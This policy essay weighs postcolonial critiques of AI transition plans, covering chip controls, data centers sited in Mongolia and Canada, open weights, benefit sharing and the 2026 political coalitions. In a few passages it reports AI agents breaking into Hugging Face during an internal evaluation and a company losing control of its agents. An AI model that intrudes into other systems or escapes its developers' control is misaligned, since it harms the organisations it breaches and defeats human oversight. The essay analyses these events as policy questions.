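The charge that a plan is colonial becomes serious when the plan fails several of these tests and the people who lose by it come largely from populations that earlier empires ruled. Failing one test doesn't necessarily make a plan colonial. Every arms treaty denies something to somebody, and governments often take land from their own citizens to build roads.

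### Nonproliferation as exclusion

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues say that every nation has an interest in limiting the AI capabilities of terrorists. They want governments to track high-end chips and stop smugglers, much as they track the materials for nuclear weapons. The controls are aimed at terrorists rather than poor countries, but it is hard to keep chips from a terrorist group without controlling what whole countries may buy, and the choice of which countries to restrict can exclude people who threaten nobody.

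A rule issued by the Biden administration in January 2025 showed how this might work. It let 18 allies buy advanced chips freely, barred China and other countries under arms embargoes, and capped most other countries at about 50,000 advanced chips through 2027 unless they obtained special terms. The Trump administration withdrew the rule that May. India, Brazil and Kenya were in the capped group, and none of the 18 allies was in Africa or Latin America. However, the rule followed American alliances more closely than colonial history. Switzerland, Poland and Israel were capped too, and the favored group included Ireland, South Korea and Taiwan, all former colonies.

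Tech Policy Press published a related criticism of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, which isn't one of the six plans. It argues that Washington's export bans hold back China's technology and so leave countries in the Global South with fewer choices, since they could lose access to affordable Chinese products without gaining American cooperation. This is plausible for chips but less convincing for models, because Chinese developers have kept releasing theirs with open weights.

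Critics have made the same complaint about the nuclear precedent for decades. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes five states, those that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, as nuclear powers and forbids its other members to acquire nuclear weapons. India never signed, and Indian officials have called the arrangement "nuclear apartheid." But in return, the treaty affirmed every member's right to peaceful nuclear technology and committed the five powers to negotiate disarmament.

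An AI agreement on that model would have to limit the leading states and guarantee other countries the use of AI in fields such as medicine and farming. Hendrycks and colleagues expect limits on the leading states, because each could sabotage a rival's bid for sole control. They also expect states to negotiate over the benefits if they later build superintelligence under joint supervision. But countries such as Bolivia and Ghana could not sabotage an American data center and would have little to offer or threaten in those negotiations. They would depend on promises that the great powers made to each other.

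The reply that restrictions bind rich states too is strongest for the halt that Scher and colleagues propose. Their limit on training would apply to American and Chinese companies, which would give up the most because they are the ones training such models. No state would keep a right to train models that others could not. But those companies would keep the models they already have, so a country that was a customer when the halt began would remain one until the halt ended.

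### Plan A's opening bargain

hardlyworking1 writes that in Plan A, the United States and China agree to pause AI research, "and by extension the rest of the world" does too. The deal would eventually expand to include every country that controls a major AI program or part of the chip supply chain, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, which sets out Daniel Kokotajlo's case for it. The Netherlands would qualify because a Dutch company makes the machines that print advanced chips. Ethiopia, with more than 120 million people, probably wouldn't.

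The Plan A contributor who writes Astral Codex Ten describes the other countries' role more bluntly. He calls them "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who agree to follow the rules and receive data centers, access to the AIs and a share of the wealth. He considers this a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, since no other country can do much with AI. He also says that the companies and factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or "client states kept on very short leashes". He was giving his own opinion, not the team's, but his observers illustrate Png's paradox because they would attend the meetings without being able to change the outcome, and would receive benefits that the two governments don't need to give.

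The plan's wording on how countries make decisions is also open to this objection. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's scenario, quotes a passage in which countries ban a training method if a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider it unsafe. In the example, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 toward AI that learns on the job. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators don't. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban covering both countries.

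The critic objects that this gives the two governments better information about each other but no procedure for settling a dispute. The World Trade Organization's dispute system, by contrast, is supposed to produce different results than power alone would. The critic mainly worries that Washington and Beijing wouldn't sign such a deal. Weak states have even more reason to object, because they lose the most when disputes are settled by power rather than fixed rules.

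One of Plan A's authors replied that the team had debated how much structure to impose and would accept a better design if someone offered one. The author also said the plan would give frontier AI to more companies in more countries than the present course does. That is a good answer to anyone who prefers the present course. But a vote weighted by clout gives the most influence to the states that already have the most power, even though the AI Futures Project wants to prevent a dangerous concentration of power.

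The critique also raises a problem that fits the theory of data colonialism. Plan A would let government monitors read what passes through AI data centers, so that neither side could train a forbidden model in secret. According to the critic, a full guarantee that companies keep no record of users' requests would cover at most 100,000 H100-class chips, a weaker guarantee would cover up to 100 million, and up to 100 billion could run with no guarantee. If a clinic in Malawi used an AI in one of these data centers, foreign monitors might be able to read its patients' questions under an agreement that Malawi didn't negotiate. The author who replied argued that surveillance would be worse under every alternative except a complete shutdown. Even if that is true, Malawians would need a way to complain about misuse of their records.

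### Open weights

Plan A advises against releasing the weights of the most capable models. In the passages that hardlyworking1 quotes, the planners argue that secret projects could use such models to start an intelligence explosion. In their default timeline, superintelligence arrives only two months after AI surpasses the top human experts. They also argue that anyone can strip the safeguards from an open model, and that terrorists might then use it to design a biological weapon. In one sentence, they write that safeguards in closed models matter for "limiting countries' AI capabilities" as well as for preventing misuse, so they mean to restrict governments as well as terrorists.

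Open weights matter to poorer countries because people can adapt a model to their own language and keep running it if the supplier raises its prices or leaves. In Kenya, the nonprofit Jacaranda Health adapted Meta's open Llama model to Swahili to help answer questions from pregnant women and new mothers. Plan A wouldn't stop Jacaranda from using a model it already has, and it would offer Kenyans access to much better closed models, but Kenyans would become more dependent on the suppliers of those models.

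*The Compute Hierarchy*, from the Abu Dhabi research center TRENDS, distinguishes access to AI from the capacity to produce it. Plan A would spread access widely, and the published algorithms would help researchers everywhere understand AI, but researchers without the chips couldn't build a frontier model.

Access also requires trust in whoever provides it. New America's *AI, Sovereignty, and Global Inequality*, an account of a discussion among experts, says that many countries outside the rich world distrust global bodies because of poor communication, broken commitments and the history of colonialism. Many of these countries are building local models for that reason.

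The Plan A author who answered the critique also said that the plan would still work "OK" without the ban on open weights. If so, the planners can't defend this exclusion as something the deal requires, and have to justify it by the danger of the models themselves. That justification is strong for a model that could help someone design a pathogen. A pandemic would probably kill more people in places with few hospitals, so Kenyans have as much reason as Americans to want such a model kept closed. The justification is much weaker for a model whose main risk is that another government might become more capable.

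### Data centers in Mongolia and Canada

In the scenario, the United States builds its new data centers in Mongolia, next to China, and China builds its own in Canada, next to the United States. Each side wants to be sure that the other couldn't break the deal and race ahead with the computers built under it. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* explains that the American chips would also need regular encrypted messages from China to keep running, and the Chinese chips would need them from the United States. If China detected cheating, it would stop the messages and destroy the American data centers. The planners prefer third countries because a rival could destroy data centers there without killing anyone or starting a world war.

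In the passage that hardlyworking1 quotes, the two powers look for the countries "least secure against their rival's military intervention". Mongolia qualifies because it couldn't keep the Chinese army out. If the deal collapsed, the United States and Canada would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips first. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that the deal dissolves or badly degrades before 2040 at about 50 percent, so a host country would have to take that risk seriously.

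The comparison with colonial rule would be more than an analogy for Mongolia, which the Qing dynasty governed from Beijing until 1911 and the Soviet Union then dominated for most of the twentieth century. Since the 1990s, Mongolian governments have built ties with what they call third neighbors, such as the United States and Japan, to avoid depending on China or Russia. Plan A would bring in a third neighbor on a large scale, but on the understanding that Chinese forces could intervene.

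The main reply is that both hosts receive money, jobs and a share in the AI economy. That largely answers the charge that the plan takes land for nothing, although the value of a share depends on its terms. Mongolia, for example, owns 34 percent of Oyu Tolgoi, a copper mine that Rio Tinto controls. The country borrowed to pay for its part of the mine and faced decades without dividends until its partner forgave about $2.4 billion of the debt in 2022.

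Small hosts can also bargain well. In 2009, Kyrgyzstan more than tripled the rent for an American air base, to $60 million a year, and in 2014 it made the Americans leave. Mongolia might do better still, because two superpowers would need its land at once. That depends on whether it had a real choice, and in the quoted passage the United States and China are the ones who agree on the sites. If Mongolia could refuse, set conditions and later close the data centers, the arrangement would resemble an ordinary lease. But the deal would be weaker if the host could close the sites at will, so the planners have a reason not to allow it.

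Few people would call Canada a colony, since it is rich, belongs to a military alliance with the United States, and would help to seize the Chinese data centers. But colonialism in the older sense applies within Canada, where companies often build on land that Indigenous nations claim. In January 2025, the chief of the Sturgeon Lake Cree Nation objected that Alberta hadn't properly consulted his people about a giant data center planned on their traditional territory. A treaty that paid the Canadian government for sites could leave such a nation out of the deal.

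### Who else would receive an income?

The citizens' dividend in Plan A goes to Americans. According to a footnote in the plan, which a reader quoted below the AI Futures Project's announcement, the real wealth of the average human rises about 200-fold during the 2030s, partly because of the dividend. That could mean other governments pay dividends too, or the figure could just be a world average.

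An average would show very little about how the gains were shared. The United States and China now produce about 43 percent of the world's output. If total output grew 200-fold and they kept all the growth, their output would grow about 464-fold and everyone else's would stay the same, but the average would still rise 200-fold. Neither hardlyworking1 nor Astral Codex Ten says how large the hosts' and observers' share would be, or whether it would go to governments or individuals.

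*Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* gives three reasons to share AI's benefits with other countries: to speed up their growth, to help them control their own technology, and to serve political aims such as winning support for an agreement. In Astral Codex Ten's account, the observers receive their share for following the rules, so it mostly serves political aims. Payments made for political reasons may shrink once the two powers no longer need anyone's cooperation.

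The other plans offer people abroad little more certainty. OpenAI addressed its proposals, including the wealth fund, mainly to the American government, and MacAskill and Moorhouse include no system of payments. The problem extends beyond transition plans. In *AI Benefit-Sharing Framework*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2025) warn that the present course could exclude billions of people from the benefits of AI, and say that existing institutions lack systematic ways to prevent this.

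In one article, MacAskill and Moorhouse's colleagues at Forethought imagine that the United States develops superintelligence and comes to produce 99 percent of the world's output. They advise less powerful countries such as Britain, Japan and South Korea to take advantage of Washington's need for their help against China. That is sensible advice for a country with chip factories or a strong research base, but most African governments have no such leverage.

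Forethought's figure also shows why income and power need to be considered separately. The rest of the world now produces about 74 percent of global output. If its share fell to 1 percent while the world economy grew 200-fold, the rest of the world would be nearly three times richer than it is today but would have almost no influence over any decision about AI.

### Why poor countries might want a plan

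The most important reply to the colonial criticism comes from researchers who share much of it. Abungu, Iradukunda and colleagues (2024) argue that advanced AI would harm poor countries in particular, in *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, a paper for the Canadian think tank CIGI. Cecil Abungu, one of the two lead authors, coordinates the ILINA Program, which studies AI safety. Several Global South researchers from the program worked on the paper, which predates all six plans.

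Many poor countries have grown by offering cheap labor, and Abungu and colleagues argue that companies that can automate a call center or a factory may move it back to their own countries. They also expect AI to make wars deadlier in regions where war is already common, and to help autocrats in countries where courts and privacy laws are weak. People in several developing countries trust AI more than people in rich countries do, which could make them easier to manipulate. Finally, a system that pursued goals its makers didn't intend could kill people everywhere. Abungu and colleagues call mass death in the Global South particularly unjust if the technology that caused it was built elsewhere and mainly benefited others.

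This is a strong argument against treating loss of control over AI as a concern only of rich countries. It doesn't depend on longtermism, although the paper notes that many communities in the Global South traditionally value care for future generations. A Kenyan government that accepted the argument would have good reason to support a limit on dangerous training runs, even one initiated by the United States and China.

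Abungu and colleagues also argue that such a government couldn't protect its people on its own. Users can get around a national block on a foreign AI service, and the data centers that run it may be abroad. They also knew of no regulator in the Global South that had investigated the use of AI in its society. This was probably too pessimistic, since Brazil's data protection authority ordered Meta in July 2024 to stop using Brazilians' personal data to train AI, and let it resume the next month only under conditions. But Brazil has more than 200 million people, and Meta might have found it easier to leave a small country than to comply.

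The paper proposes that countries of the Global South form coalitions and press AI companies and Western governments while advanced AI is still under development. So it supports the planners' view of the danger, but it doesn't justify negotiating without the people it describes. A planner could answer that two governments can reach a deal faster than 190 can. That is a reason for the United States and China to start the talks, but not for other countries to remain observers once they have joined.

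### Whose idea of progress?

Abungu and colleagues also think that advanced AI could deepen the dominance of Western culture. Models learn from internet text that represents some societies far more than others, and the people who rate answers or write principles for a model are influenced by their own backgrounds. The paper cites a study that found OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo gave much more secular answers than GPT-3, and attributed the change to training on human feedback. They think fine-tuning a model on local data may not help much, because it doesn't change the model's basic judgments of right and wrong.

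Plan A leaves some room for different values. According to Astral Codex Ten, each country with AIs would probably give them its own values, or let companies and individuals choose, and the AIs would bargain over any conflicts. Countries without AIs would have to accept the results. The same article says a supplement to the plan considers what kind of auction should decide who gets which galaxies. Richer bidders would have an advantage, so inequality on Earth could carry over into the ownership of space.

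In fairness, Plan A and the proposed halt don't treat superintelligence as progress to be pursued whatever the consequences, since both would delay it. But both assume that humanity will build it eventually. A people who didn't want that future could refuse the technology for themselves, but they couldn't avoid its effects. The plans and their critics disagree about the premise that anyone is entitled to make that choice for them, and more signatories wouldn't settle that disagreement.

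### Is the colonial frame too broad?

Some critics of the colonial frame care as much about colonialism as the people who use it. Eve Tuck and K. Wayne Yang argued in *Decolonization Is Not a Metaphor* (2012) that decolonization means returning land to Indigenous peoples, and that using the word for other reforms lets people feel better without returning any. The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objected in *Against Decolonisation* (2022) that scholars now apply the idea to almost everything. He thinks this denies Africans credit for their own choices, because it treats anything they adopted from Europe as something Europe imposed on them. None of the three was writing about AI plans, but Táíwò's criticism would fairly apply to a theory that rules out a Kenyan minister choosing Plan A for good reasons.

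Guan's *The Differentiated Global South* makes a similar point about AI. These countries, it argues, are neither a single bloc nor passive recipients of other people's rules. India and Brazil can bargain in ways that Malawi can't. Couldry and Mejias's version of the theory is the least able to account for such differences. If companies colonize everyone whose data they take, the term applies equally to a person in Zurich and one in Ulaanbaatar, though Plan A would expose only one of them to a foreign army. Mohamed and colleagues avoid this problem by asking who held power before and who holds it now.

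TRENDS uses a narrower term, "structural power", for control of the chips, data centers and energy that others need. The term accurately describes the position of Plan A's observers without making any claim about history, and it applies equally well to China, which was a victim of foreign empires. It is probably a better description of chip controls than "colonial", since the American rule of 2025 capped chip exports to Switzerland as well as Kenya.

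History does help in assessing the Mongolian data centers. In 1946, an American naval officer asked the people of Bikini, in the Marshall Islands, to leave their atoll so that the United States could test atomic bombs there "for the good of mankind". The islanders agreed, but they probably could not have refused, because American forces already controlled the islands. A tribunal later awarded Marshall Islanders more than $2 billion for damage from the tests, but most of it remains unpaid because the compensation fund started with only $150 million.

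Calling this colonial emphasizes that the same government made the request, controlled the islands and decided what the good of mankind required. Someone who called it unfair might mean only that the islanders should have received more money. Mongolia is an independent state and could refuse in a way that the people of Bikini couldn't. But the planners would also be asking for its land for the sake of humanity, on behalf of two governments far stronger than its own. Before discussing the price, its parliament would need to know what would happen if it refused.

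## What do the critics propose instead, and would it work?

Critics who reject a transition plan still have to say what governments and companies should do about AI, and many have done so in policy agendas, research programs and demands to employers. They weren't responding to the six plans, so it would be unfair to expect their proposals to cover superintelligence in as much detail as a draft treaty. But readers can ask the same questions about these proposals that critics ask about the plans: who would act, by what legal means, and what would happen if the forecast behind them were wrong?

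The answers depend on how AI develops. Progress might level off near current capabilities, or systems that can automate AI research might arrive within a few years. The evidence of 2026 doesn't rule out either case.

### Four programs

The most detailed program is the AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action*, the last chapter of its 2025 report *Artificial Power*. The institute wants legislatures to ban some uses of AI, because a ban is easier to enforce than a duty to assess risks. These uses include emotion detection, social scoring, denying health insurance claims, replacing public school teachers, and using surveillance data to set prices or wages. For other uses, companies would have to prove that their systems work and do no harm, and independent testers would check the systems throughout their development and use.

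The institute would also separate the layers of the industry. Cloud companies, which rent out computing power, could no longer sell foundation models, the large general models that other firms use to build products. Chip designers could no longer invest in AI developers. Governments would stop building of large data centers until rules protected neighbors and electricity customers.

Among other remedies, the AI Now Institute wants agencies to more often make companies delete models trained on improperly obtained data. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has done this in cases against the photo app Everalbum and the children's weight-loss app Kurbo. But the institute found that in January 2025 only the FTC and one other federal enforcement agency were known to have the technical staff to investigate AI, and that both teams had since shrunk.

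Its best evidence of success comes from workplaces. Nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a large American health care company, stopped the rollout of a program that underestimated how sick patients were. A union in Pennsylvania negotiated a board of workers to oversee the state government's use of generative AI. These cases show that employees can control a tool where they work. But they had an employer to bargain with, which a town threatened by another country's AI system would not have.

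The People's AI Action Plan is broader and much less specific. More than 90 organizations launched it in July 2025, the day before the Trump administration was due to publish its own AI Action Plan. They included Friends of the Earth, National Nurses United and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, according to Common Dreams. The launch text, in Public Citizen's *People's AI Action Plan Launches to Provide Counter-Weight*, calls for shared prosperity and a sustainable future but leaves the "concrete pathways" to the signatories. One signatory, the Open Markets Institute, calls for structural separation, equal treatment of customers, and a right to move one's data between services in *Open Markets Demands a People's AI Action Plan*. The common text states one definite principle, that the people most affected should decide where AI is used and whether some systems are used at all. But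 a legislator who agreed with the whole text still wouldn't know which bill to introduce. Several of OpenAI's twenty ideas have the same weakness.

DAIR proposes research that builds systems with a stated use, as Gebru advises, and it favors small ones. Asmelash Teka Hadgu, a fellow at the institute, co-founded Lesan, which translates Amharic and Tigrinya, two languages that larger companies had neglected. DAIR's researchers have also used satellite images to map South African townships and study how apartheid-era segregation persists. Tigrinya speakers and township residents can judge whether the translations and maps are right. Oldenburg and Papyshev add that DAIR wants communities to lead such research and share its authorship.

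Data workers' organizations make the most immediate demands. In May 2024, 97 data workers in Kenya asked President Biden in a letter to make American technology companies respect labor law and unions there. UNI Global Union's alliance of content moderators' unions has called for limits on exposure to disturbing material, an end to unrealistic quotas, living wages, and counseling that continues after a contract ends. The unions want employers and the AI companies that hire them to accept these terms in binding agreements.

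| Program | Who would have to act | Legal means | Harm it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Now Institute, on uses of AI | Legislatures and enforcement agencies | Bans, required testing, orders to delete models | Surveillance pricing, wrongly denied care, false claims about products |
| AI Now Institute, on the industry | Legislatures, antitrust agencies and local governments | Separation of businesses, conditions on construction | Concentrated power, pollution, higher electricity bills |
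| People's AI Action Plan | Mainly American governments | Left to each signatory | Harms to workers, consumers and communities |
| DAIR | Researchers and their funders | None needed to begin | Systems that nobody can test or hold to a purpose |
| Data workers' organizations | AI developers and their suppliers | Labor law, lawsuits, collective agreements | Trauma, low pay, insecure work |

### If progress levels off

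These programs suit a world in which AI progress levels off, because most of their measures address harms that are already occurring. A ban on setting wages from surveillance data would help a delivery driver whether or not models improved again. Separating cloud companies from model developers could take years of litigation, but there would be time for that if progress had leveled off.

The programs would still have drawbacks. The AI Now Institute says that fighting concentrated power requires rejecting large-scale AI, but some of the small systems DAIR favors depend on large ones. Jacaranda Health, a nonprofit in Nairobi, for example, built its Swahili service for pregnant women on Meta's general Llama model, which it could hardly have trained itself. If nobody trained new general models, such groups could keep adapting the old ones, but these would gradually fall behind changes in medicine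 and language.

Public alternatives are also hard to build. The AI Now Institute shows this with the history of the National AI Research Resource, which a government commission proposed in 2021 to give researchers computing power outside the largest companies. When a pilot began in 2024, Nvidia contributed $24 million worth of computing and OpenAI contributed $1 million in credits for its own models. The pilot helped more than 300 researchers, but it made them depend on the companies it was meant to counterbalance.

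### If AI can soon do AI research

In the faster case, the programs divide into measures that would still help and measures that would leave the main danger untouched.

| Measure | If progress levels off | If AI can soon do AI research |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | Victims can recover their losses | Deters accidents a company could pay for, but not the largest |
| Independent testing | Exposes discrimination and false claims | Could reveal dangerous behavior, if testers see unreleased models and someone can act on the results |
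| Whistleblower protection | Exposes abuses that employers hide | Exposes incidents and shortcuts inside AI companies |
| Limits on concentration | More choice and probably lower prices | Less power for any one company, but possibly more companies racing |
| Conditions on data centers | Protect neighbors and electricity customers | Slow the growth of computing power where they apply |
| Bans on particular uses | End specific abuses | No direct effect on loss of control |
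| Data workers' protections | Better pay and health | Little effect on loss of control, and fewer workers to protect |
| Small, task-specific systems | Tools that people can test | No effect on companies that build general systems |

Liability helps in both cases because a company that expects to pay for an accident will spend money to prevent it. The incentive weakens once the damage exceeds what the company could pay. The economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers estimated in 2020 that COVID-19 would cost the United States $16 trillion. If OpenAI caused a disaster of that size and paid out its full spring 2026 valuation, victims would recover about 5 percent of their losses. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed in 2024 that courts award extra damages for smaller accidents that could have become catastrophes. A company would then pay while it still had money, but the remedy works only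 if a smaller accident happens before the catastrophe.

Independent testing would have to start before a company releases a model. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were in an internal evaluation, and a company that automated AI research might keep its best systems to itself for months. A law that applied only to products wouldn't cover either case. The AI Now Institute asks for oversight of development as well as use, but its roadmap doesn't specify who could stop a training run after a failed test. The institute would also prohibit foundation models in places such as nuclear facilities and power grids until the models passed traditional engineering tests. That would stop an operator from installing an unsafe model, but it wouldn't stop an agent from breaking into the operator's network.

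Whistleblower protection costs little and can help a content moderator as much as an engineer. In October 2026, the New York City Council considered a strong version that would give whistleblowers part of the fines paid by AI companies that break the law, according to the Associated Press' *AI Insiders Voice Alarms to NYC Council* (2026). But there would be few such fines unless legislators first made the dangerous conduct illegal. An engineer who reports that her company is training a model it can't control, for example, may be describing something legal.

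The AI Now Institute's proposed limits on concentration would reduce the danger that one company dominates everyone else, but they might increase the danger that competitors cut corners on safety. Under the proposal, Google would have to give up either its cloud computing business or its development of the Gemini models. A cloud company with no model of its own might be more willing to report a customer's dangerous training run, though it would still have a financial reason to keep the customer. But if antitrust policy created more developers, a pause would be harder to arrange, since ten companies would have to agree instead of three.

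DAIR's program is unusual because its value here depends on how many people follow it. If every laboratory built only small tools, nobody would build a general system that could escape control. Small systems could still be dangerous, because they can do a harmful task well. In 2022, researchers at an American drug company reported that a program for designing medicines had generated 40,000 potentially lethal molecules in under six hours. The companies closest to automating AI research have no reason to follow DAIR's example voluntarily. A law could let developers sell only systems with a stated and tested purpose, much as medicines need approval for a stated use. Such a law would come close to the halt that Scher and colleagues want, but it would also have to cover systems a company uses only for its own research.

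### What the critics leave out

The AI Now Institute's roadmap includes no agreement with other countries and no response to a system that its developer can't control. Whether these omissions are flaws depends on the institute's own aims, just as flaws in the planners' proposals depend on theirs. The institute wants the public to regain control over the direction of AI. The public couldn't control such a system either, so if one is possible, the omissions would undermine the institute's aim.

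The institute could answer that it has seen no good evidence for the danger. One of its scientists, Boyan Milanov, attributes the agents' behavior in 2026 to companies not following standard cybersecurity practice (AI Now Institute, 2026). He is probably right about much of what happened in July. Enforcing ordinary security rules would reduce the danger either way, and the institute's demand for independent oversight could include them. But standard precautions are designed to stop human attackers and familiar software. They would need to become stronger as the agents did, and somebody would have to decide when they were no longer enough.

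Small additions to the institute's own measures would make the omission less serious. Legislators could let a regulator halt a training run after a failed test and extend deletion orders to models that have broken into other systems. A deletion order would come too late if copies had already spread, so the regulator would need to act early. These additions would still bind only companies within the country's reach. A government worried about foreign developers would need something like the agreements in the transition plans, and the postcolonial objections to those agreements would apply to it too.

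DAIR and the data workers' organizations have a better excuse for saying little about loss of control than the signatories of the People's AI Action Plan. A research institute can show that another kind of AI is useful without writing a treaty, and a union has to protect its members first. But the plan's signatories promise "security for all" and address national policy. They can't reasonably demand a mechanism for every promise in OpenAI's paper when their own plan has none.

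### Attempts to join AI ethics and AI safety

In July 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar and the sociologist Alondra Nelson published an editorial in *Science* titled "AI safety on whose terms?" Nelson had led White House work on a proposed bill of rights for people affected by AI. She and Lazar accepted that safety matters but objected to leaving it to technologists. They argued that technical changes alone can't make a model safe, because the harm it does also depends on who uses it, for what, and under which institutions. For the same reason, they thought no single group of experts should decide which risks count.

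The critics' approach would give people a better way to set priorities, but it doesn't tell them which problems to put first. A citizens' panel that heard from warehouse workers and alignment researchers might still have money for only one inspection office, though it would at least have to explain its choice to the group whose request it turned down.

A theory from the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh could make some of those choices easier. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2025), she distinguishes decisive risk, in which one event such as a takeover by a superintelligence destroys humanity or its prospects, from accumulative risk, in which AI causes many smaller disruptions that leave society less able to withstand the next one. For instance, manipulation, surveillance and economic shocks might reduce people's trust in their institutions over many years. A cyberattack that a healthier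 society would have survived could then cause a permanent collapse.

Like Loi and colleagues' argument about weakened democracies, the theory supports some of the critics' measures as ways to help societies survive. Limits on surveillance pricing or deepfakes might keep a society strong enough to withstand other shocks, though they wouldn't stop a rogue superintelligence. The theory also suggests that a limit on training runs isn't sufficient, because many small systems could do the damage together. Its weakness is that nobody knows how much gradual damage a society can withstand. Countries have recovered from wars, famines and long dictatorships, and a collapse is usually far from extinction. Without some way to measure how the damage accumulates, advocates could call almost any harm "existential" to get a government to act on it.

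Kasirzadeh and the computer scientist Balint Gyevnar then reviewed 383 papers, most of them peer-reviewed, to find out what safety researchers work on. Their study, *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), published in Nature Machine Intelligence, found that many of the papers were about practical problems in existing systems, such as noisy data, deliberate attacks, poor monitoring and behavior that people can't explain. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that defining safety by existential risk excludes researchers who do this work, and may turn people who doubt the extreme forecasts against useful safety measures.

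The count is good evidence that "AI safety" has never been only about extinction. It is weaker evidence about the alignment community, which publishes much of its work in preprints and forum posts that a search of mostly peer-reviewed literature would miss. Shared methods don't imply shared priorities, either. Someone who makes a medical scanner resist bad data and someone who tests a model for deception may use the same mathematics but disagree about what a government should fund first.

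### The alliance of 2026

Politicians and campaigners went further than the academics in 2026, mostly because they now had common opponents. In March, more than 40 organizations, including the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders, backed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*. Particle.news' *Broad Coalition Unveils 'Pro‑Human AI' Declaration Calling for Human Control* lists the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the consumer advocate Ralph Nader, the economist Daron Acemoglu and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon as signatories. The declaration calls for human control of AI and shared prosperity, and opposes monopolies.

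Later that month, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to stop the construction of data centers. The ban would last until the federal government passed rules to make AI safe and share the wealth it creates, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A representative of the data center industry replied that a moratorium would risk "rationing access to digital services".

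The bill shows how hard it is to serve every member of the alliance at once. Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* points out that the bill never defines "safe" or "effective" and doesn't discuss how to reach an international treaty. Transformer considers its export restrictions, which are meant to keep developers from moving abroad, a stopgap. Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) reported that by May Sanders was also proposing cooperation with China on AI safety. The bill would limit new data centers rather than training runs, so companies could keep developing more capable models in the ones they already had.

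The Hugging Face intrusion brought the groups closer. In a ChinaTalk discussion in September, the writer Jasmine Sun said the left had long distrusted safety researchers because it saw them as part of the same Silicon Valley tribe as the companies. She credited Sanders with doing more than anyone to change this. Public anger about data centers was already high when people learned that a company had lost control of its agents, and the two concerns merged. Sun still doubted that many voters would rank AI among their top five issues, and she wasn't sure that the public feared extinction in particular.

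That month, the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter, hosted a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington. Sanders, Bannon and the actor Ashley Judd attended, according to The New Republic's *What Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon Have in Common*. Representative Greg Casar won loud applause when he said that the solution was to ban systems "too powerful for humans to control". He and Sanders were preparing a bill to prohibit the development of superintelligence. Casar also wants to tax companies that profit from layoffs, and Sanders wants a public fund that owns part of the AI industry. The two men therefore come closest to a program that covers both loss of control and the distribution of power.

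Some conservatives have also joined the campaign against data centers. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026) describes Humans First, a group chaired by longtime Tea Party figure Amy Kremer. Conservative outlets have disavowed the group, and opponents accuse it of being a front aligned with the left. The Jerusalem Post reports that conservative and left-wing opponents of data centers share a distrust of large technology companies and concerns about power and water use, job losses and surveillance, but it doesn't list extinction among those concerns.

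The alliance also has an opponent in Leading the Future, a political committee backed by AI investors and executives that started with $140 million, according to Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power*. The committee spent millions to defeat Alex Bores, a New York legislator who championed state regulation of AI. The Guardrails Alliance, which employees of the leading AI companies organized in response, has much less money.

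One of its advisers, themayadecline (2026), argues for staying together in *I was Zohran's campaign manager*, a post on the alignment forum LessWrong. The adviser argues that any law that substantially reduces existential risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so safety advocates need unions and populists experienced in fighting corporations. The adviser adds that laws against wrongly denied health benefits or uncompensated job losses also help, because those harms weaken society's ability to withstand a catastrophe. This is close to Kasirzadeh's theory, used here as a reason to campaign.

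However, groups that oppose the same companies may still want different policies. If companies agreed to pay for all their electricity, build clean power plants and hire local workers, many opponents of data centers would have what they wanted, but developers could still train any model they liked. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment, whom Transformer quotes, expects such compromises to hurt safety advocates because environmental and labor groups have more supporters. A strict testing law could do the reverse, satisfying safety advocates while the gas turbines kept running in Southaven. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* adds that people who defeat a data center in their own neighborhood may then lose interest in AI.

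The alliance had not won over the Democratic Party either. Axios' *2028 Dems dodge on Bernie's push to pause AI* (2026) reported in August that leading Democrats avoided supporting Sanders's pause, although candidates across the political spectrum had begun to favor state pauses on data centers.

### The critics who kept their distance

Several groups opposed the same companies for reasons other than the risk of extinction. The AI Now Institute held its own People's AI Assembly in New York on October 19 with the news organization More Perfect Union. The speakers included Karen Hao, the writer Naomi Klein and the city's mayor, Zohran Mamdani. TechRadar's *Nothing has to be* reports that Mamdani criticized the idea that only AI developers can regulate AI, calling this an attempt to escape accountability without hurting the companies' stock market value.

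The AI Now Institute wrote in its *Press* (2026) listings that its chief AI scientist, Heidy Khlaaf, distinguishes real safety concerns from "unsubstantiated extinction claims". Khlaaf recommends the established risk assessment methods that engineers use for systems such as nuclear plants. Those methods require a developer to define what a system will do and show that it does so safely. This is very difficult for a general model, so applying the methods strictly might delay AI more than some transition plans would.

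DSA Tech Action, the Democratic Socialists of America's technology group in New York, objected to the City Council's hearing on October 5. Its guide for people who wanted to testify, *Listen to New Yorkers Not Billionaires* (2026), complained that the council had called the hearing because industry leaders spoke of extinction "in the distant future", and urged New Yorkers to talk about face recognition, electricity bills and surveillance pricing instead. The complaint about giving companies a platform was fair, since staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta testified. But people who had recently left AI companies testified too. One of them, Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, was not there to defend the industry. He told the council that on the present path humanity would more likely than not lose control of AI.

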